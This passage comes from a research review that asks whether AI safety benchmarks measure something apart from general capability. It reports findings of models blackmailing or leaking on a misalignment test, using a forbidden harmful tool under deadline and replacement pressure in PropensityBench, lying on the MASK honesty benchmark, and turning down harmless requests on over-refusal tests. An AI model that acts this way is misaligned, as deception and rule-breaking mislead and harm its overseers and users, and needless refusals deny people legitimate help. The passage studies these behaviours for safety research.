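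Adjusting for capability removes any real safety gain that comes with it, such as a stronger model's ability to recognise and refuse a request that is part of a fraud. If all progress on two safety benchmarks came from such gains, their partial correlation would be zero even if both measured safety well. A partial correlation therefore cannot show how safe a capable model is, because it only compares models of similar capability.

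Errors in the capability measure also affect the result. Suppose two benchmarks have nothing in common except that each correlates at 0.7 with true capability. They then correlate at 0.49 with each other, and adjusting for true capability would reduce this to zero. But if the available measure correlates at only 0.8 with true capability, each benchmark correlates at 0.56 with the measure, and adjusting for it leaves a partial correlation of 0.26. An analyst might mistake this remaining correlation for a shared safety property, when it comes from capability that the measure missed. MMLU and GPQA, for example, could easily miss skill with tools, which affects scores on agent benchmarks.

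A capability measure can also include some safety behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they counted refusals as wrong answers. This scoring is harmless on a test of dangerous knowledge, where a low score counts as safe. But if a capability benchmark contained many such questions, a cautious model would score as if it didn't know the answers, and adjusting for capability would remove part of the caution the analyst wanted to measure.

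Adjusting for capability can also raise a correlation. If two safety benchmarks are uncorrelated, but one correlates with capability at 0.5 and the other at −0.5, their partial correlation is 0.33, because their opposite correlations with capability had masked a positive relationship between them.

### Differences between developers

Models with similar capability can behave very differently. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same average on MMLU and GPQA, but on the misalignment test o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. A score of 1 means the model never blackmailed or leaked.

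After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in misalignment ranks and 57% in jailbreak ranks, across seven developers with at least three models each. When they left out one developer at a time, these shares stayed between 27% and 39% for misalignment and between 41% and 69% for jailbreaks, so no single company produced the pattern.

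They also calculated the correlation between capability and safety within each of the six developers that had four or more models.

| Developer | Models | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

The correlations for individual developers are very rough. Even if capability and safety were unrelated, four models would rank in exactly opposite order on the two by chance 1 time in 24. But if capability by itself made models safer or less safe, the correlation should have the same sign for most developers, and it doesn't. The correlation across all models therefore depends partly on which developers are in the sample, as it did for TruthfulQA in the 2024 data on model families.

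The developers probably differ in their safety training, but the study cannot confirm this. Models from the same developer also share training text and a style of answering, and may share abilities that MMLU and GPQA do not measure.

### Sorting 56 benchmarks by concept

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models ranging from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the benchmarks do, two tests of bias should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of reasoning.

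The team first found the phrase that each benchmark's creators used for what it measures. They then assigned the benchmark to a broader concept, using HELM's categories where these existed and grouping the rest by similarity. For example, SG-Bench's creators wrote of "safety discrimination capabilities" and Aegis's creators called theirs a "content safety dataset", so the team put both under safety detection. This gave four capability concepts covering 17 benchmarks and seven safety concepts covering 39.

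Some of the groupings are loose. The unsafe-behaviour group contains WMDP, which tests knowledge, along with tests of sycophancy and of attitudes linked to advanced AI risks. TruthfulQA, one of the main safety benchmarks in the 2024 study, appears under knowledge because HELM had put it there.

The team excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the typical one, and four on which the format of the answers had distorted the rankings, leaving 48. One of the benchmarks with distorted rankings, bAbI, includes 52 questions whose correct answer is a route of two steps, such as "west north". The instructions required a one-word reply, and 47 of the models got all 52 questions wrong.

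Among benchmarks for the same concept, capability benchmarks agreed with each other much more than safety benchmarks did, with an average Spearman correlation 0.29 higher. Benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias were especially inconsistent, with many correlations near or below zero.

Leaving summarisation aside, capability benchmarks for different concepts correlated just as strongly as those for the same concept, so good sorting does not explain why they agreed. Tests of knowledge and reasoning ranked the models in much the same way, as one would expect if a general factor dominates both. Desai and colleagues did not remove that factor, but they suggest that later work could subtract PC1 from each benchmark before comparing them, a form of the adjustment described above.

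Safety benchmarks have no obvious counterpart to the general capability factor. Whether a reply is safe can depend on the task, the user and the judge's standards, so a good test of racial bias in hiring may not agree with a good test of gender stereotypes in stories. Desai and colleagues stress that their method detects disagreement without explaining it, and that low correlations do not show that the benchmarks are badly built.

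### Testing one question at a time

Rankings discard most of the information in a model's answers. Desai and colleagues therefore also used item response theory to compare individual questions from the 37 benchmarks whose answers were either right or wrong. Their formula is the one used for Epoch AI's index, but with questions in place of benchmarks and the same slope for every question. They fitted it to each pair of benchmarks, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. If the version with separate abilities predicts no better, the two benchmarks may well measure the same thing.

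The predictions were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks for the same concept | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks for the same concept | 0.032 |
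| One ethics and one capability benchmark | 0.012 |
| One unsafe-behaviour and one capability benchmark | 0.016 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

Separate abilities helped more for safety benchmarks, which agrees with the rankings. But the gains are small, and the intervals look too narrow. The interval for safety benchmarks, 0.0319 to 0.0326, comes from resampling questions, so it leaves out uncertainty about the choice of models.

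The largest gain may be misleading, because a single tendency towards caution might explain both refusal and over-refusal scores quite well. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests, and their scores correlated at −0.42 on average with refusal scores. A cautious model does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. The one-ability version assumes that a better model scores higher on both, so it cannot describe this pattern unless someone reverses one of the scores.

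### Overlap between safety and capability

In the rankings, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. The average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe. This fits the 2024 results for WMDP and sycophancy, which are both in the unsafe-behaviour group.

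Desai and colleagues examined BBQ's accuracy score more closely because it is often the only measure of bias that developers report when they release a commercial model. On average, the score's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (interval 0.07 to 0.23). Burnell and colleagues had found in 2023 that BBQ loads on a reasoning factor. Part of the gap could arise because bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that even a modest correlation with reasoning benchmarks would be higher. But OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, did correlate more with its own concept than with capability, by at least 0.52 for each of the three capability concepts tested.

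Scores on another bias benchmark, from the DecodingTrust collection, correlated with models' knowledge. In this benchmark, a model uses a person's age, sex, race and education to predict whether they earn more than $50,000, and it scores worse when its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequalities may make predictions that differ more between groups.

The way researchers mark answers also affects which benchmarks have correlated scores. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. The effect was strongest for benchmarks that use another language model to mark answers. Format and concept are hard to separate here, because nearly all the refusal tests use a language model as the marker and none of the other tests do.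 The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, grouped with the other multiple-choice tests instead of the other refusal tests. Format may therefore partly explain why TruthfulQA scores tracked capability much more closely in 2024 when models chose an answer than when they wrote one.

The team rechecked nine of their main results separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight held in both groups, and the ninth had the same direction but was less certain. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among the earlier models and 0.38 among the later ones.

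### Tests meant to separate behaviour from ability

Researchers can also try to design a benchmark so that ability matters less. *PropensityBench* gives a model, working as an agent, a safe tool and a harmful tool that could each complete the same task. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error that the model cannot fix. Messages then put increasing pressure on the model to finish, for example by mentioning a deadline or the possibility that the model will be replaced. The model fails if it ever uses the harmful tool.

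Across 12 models, the average failure rate rose from 19% without pressure to 47% with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 failed in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%. The failures were not due to ignorance of the rules, since the models correctly identified the forbidden tool as not allowed in more than 99% of cases when the researchers asked.

The researchers concluded that safety of this kind is largely separate from capability because the correlation with LMArena ratings, which come from users' votes between chatbots, was about 0.10. But with only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the figure refers to the failure rate or its opposite, so the direction of the correlation is unclear. Users' votes are also an imperfect measure of capability, since they correlated at only 0.62 with the capabilities score in 2024.

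A comparison within one model is more convincing because the model is equally capable in both conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 16% of scenarios when the forbidden tool had an alarming name and in 59% when it had a harmless one, even though the warning about the tool's effects was the same. Ability still seems to matter for weak models, which may not follow the instructions properly. Even without pressure, Llama 3.1 8B failed in 38% of scenarios and the 70B version in 12%.

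On the MASK honesty benchmark, the correlation of −0.60 between honesty and training compute comes partly from weak models that have no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. When they also pressured each model ten times per example and counted it as dishonest on that example if it lied even once, there was no correlation.

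The table of published scores gives lies as a share of the cases where a model clearly lied or was clearly honest, leaving out evasive answers and missing beliefs.

| Model | Accuracy | Lies, all examples | Lies, clear cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21% | 15% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 33% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 27% | 36% |

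The share of lies rose by 34 percentage points from the smallest Qwen model to the largest across all examples, and by 19 points in clear cases. Evasive answers and missing beliefs therefore explain less than half of the rise. The two Claude models are almost equally accurate, but the newer one lied much less often when it gave a clear answer, so accuracy evidently does not determine honesty.

In an experiment that supports this, Ren and colleagues added an honesty instruction to the prompts of two Llama 2 models, and the models' honesty scores rose by 12 and 9 points. The instruction could not have given the models more knowledge. Some of the gain may have come from evasive answers, which the score does not count as lies.

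### Comparison with the 2024 correlations

The newer studies differ from the 2024 study in their models, their tests and their measures of capability, so only rough comparisons are possible.

| Property | 2024 correlation with the capabilities score | Later correlation | Later capability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 (26 chat models) | 0.08 (21 models), 0.34 (41 models) | MMLU and GPQA |
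| Truthfulness or honesty | 0.81 (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) | −0.60 (MASK) | Training compute |
| Avoiding harmful actions as an agent | Not tested | −0.44 (21 models), −0.16 (40 models) | MMLU and GPQA |
| Avoiding a forbidden tool under pressure | Not tested | About 0.10, direction unclear | LMArena ratings |

The change for jailbreaks, between −0.31 and 0.34, is about 2.5 standard errors if the models are independent, but it is less certain than that because models from the same developer are similar. Developers may have given their strongest models better refusal training since 2024, which would fit the large differences between companies. The requests and the ways of disguising them also changed, and either could have affected the result.

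The capability measures are probably a smaller problem for this comparison. MMLU alone correlated at 0.83 with the capabilities score among the 2024 chat models, so an average that includes MMLU should rank most models similarly. The two honesty results can both be right because TruthfulQA rewards knowledge and MASK does not.
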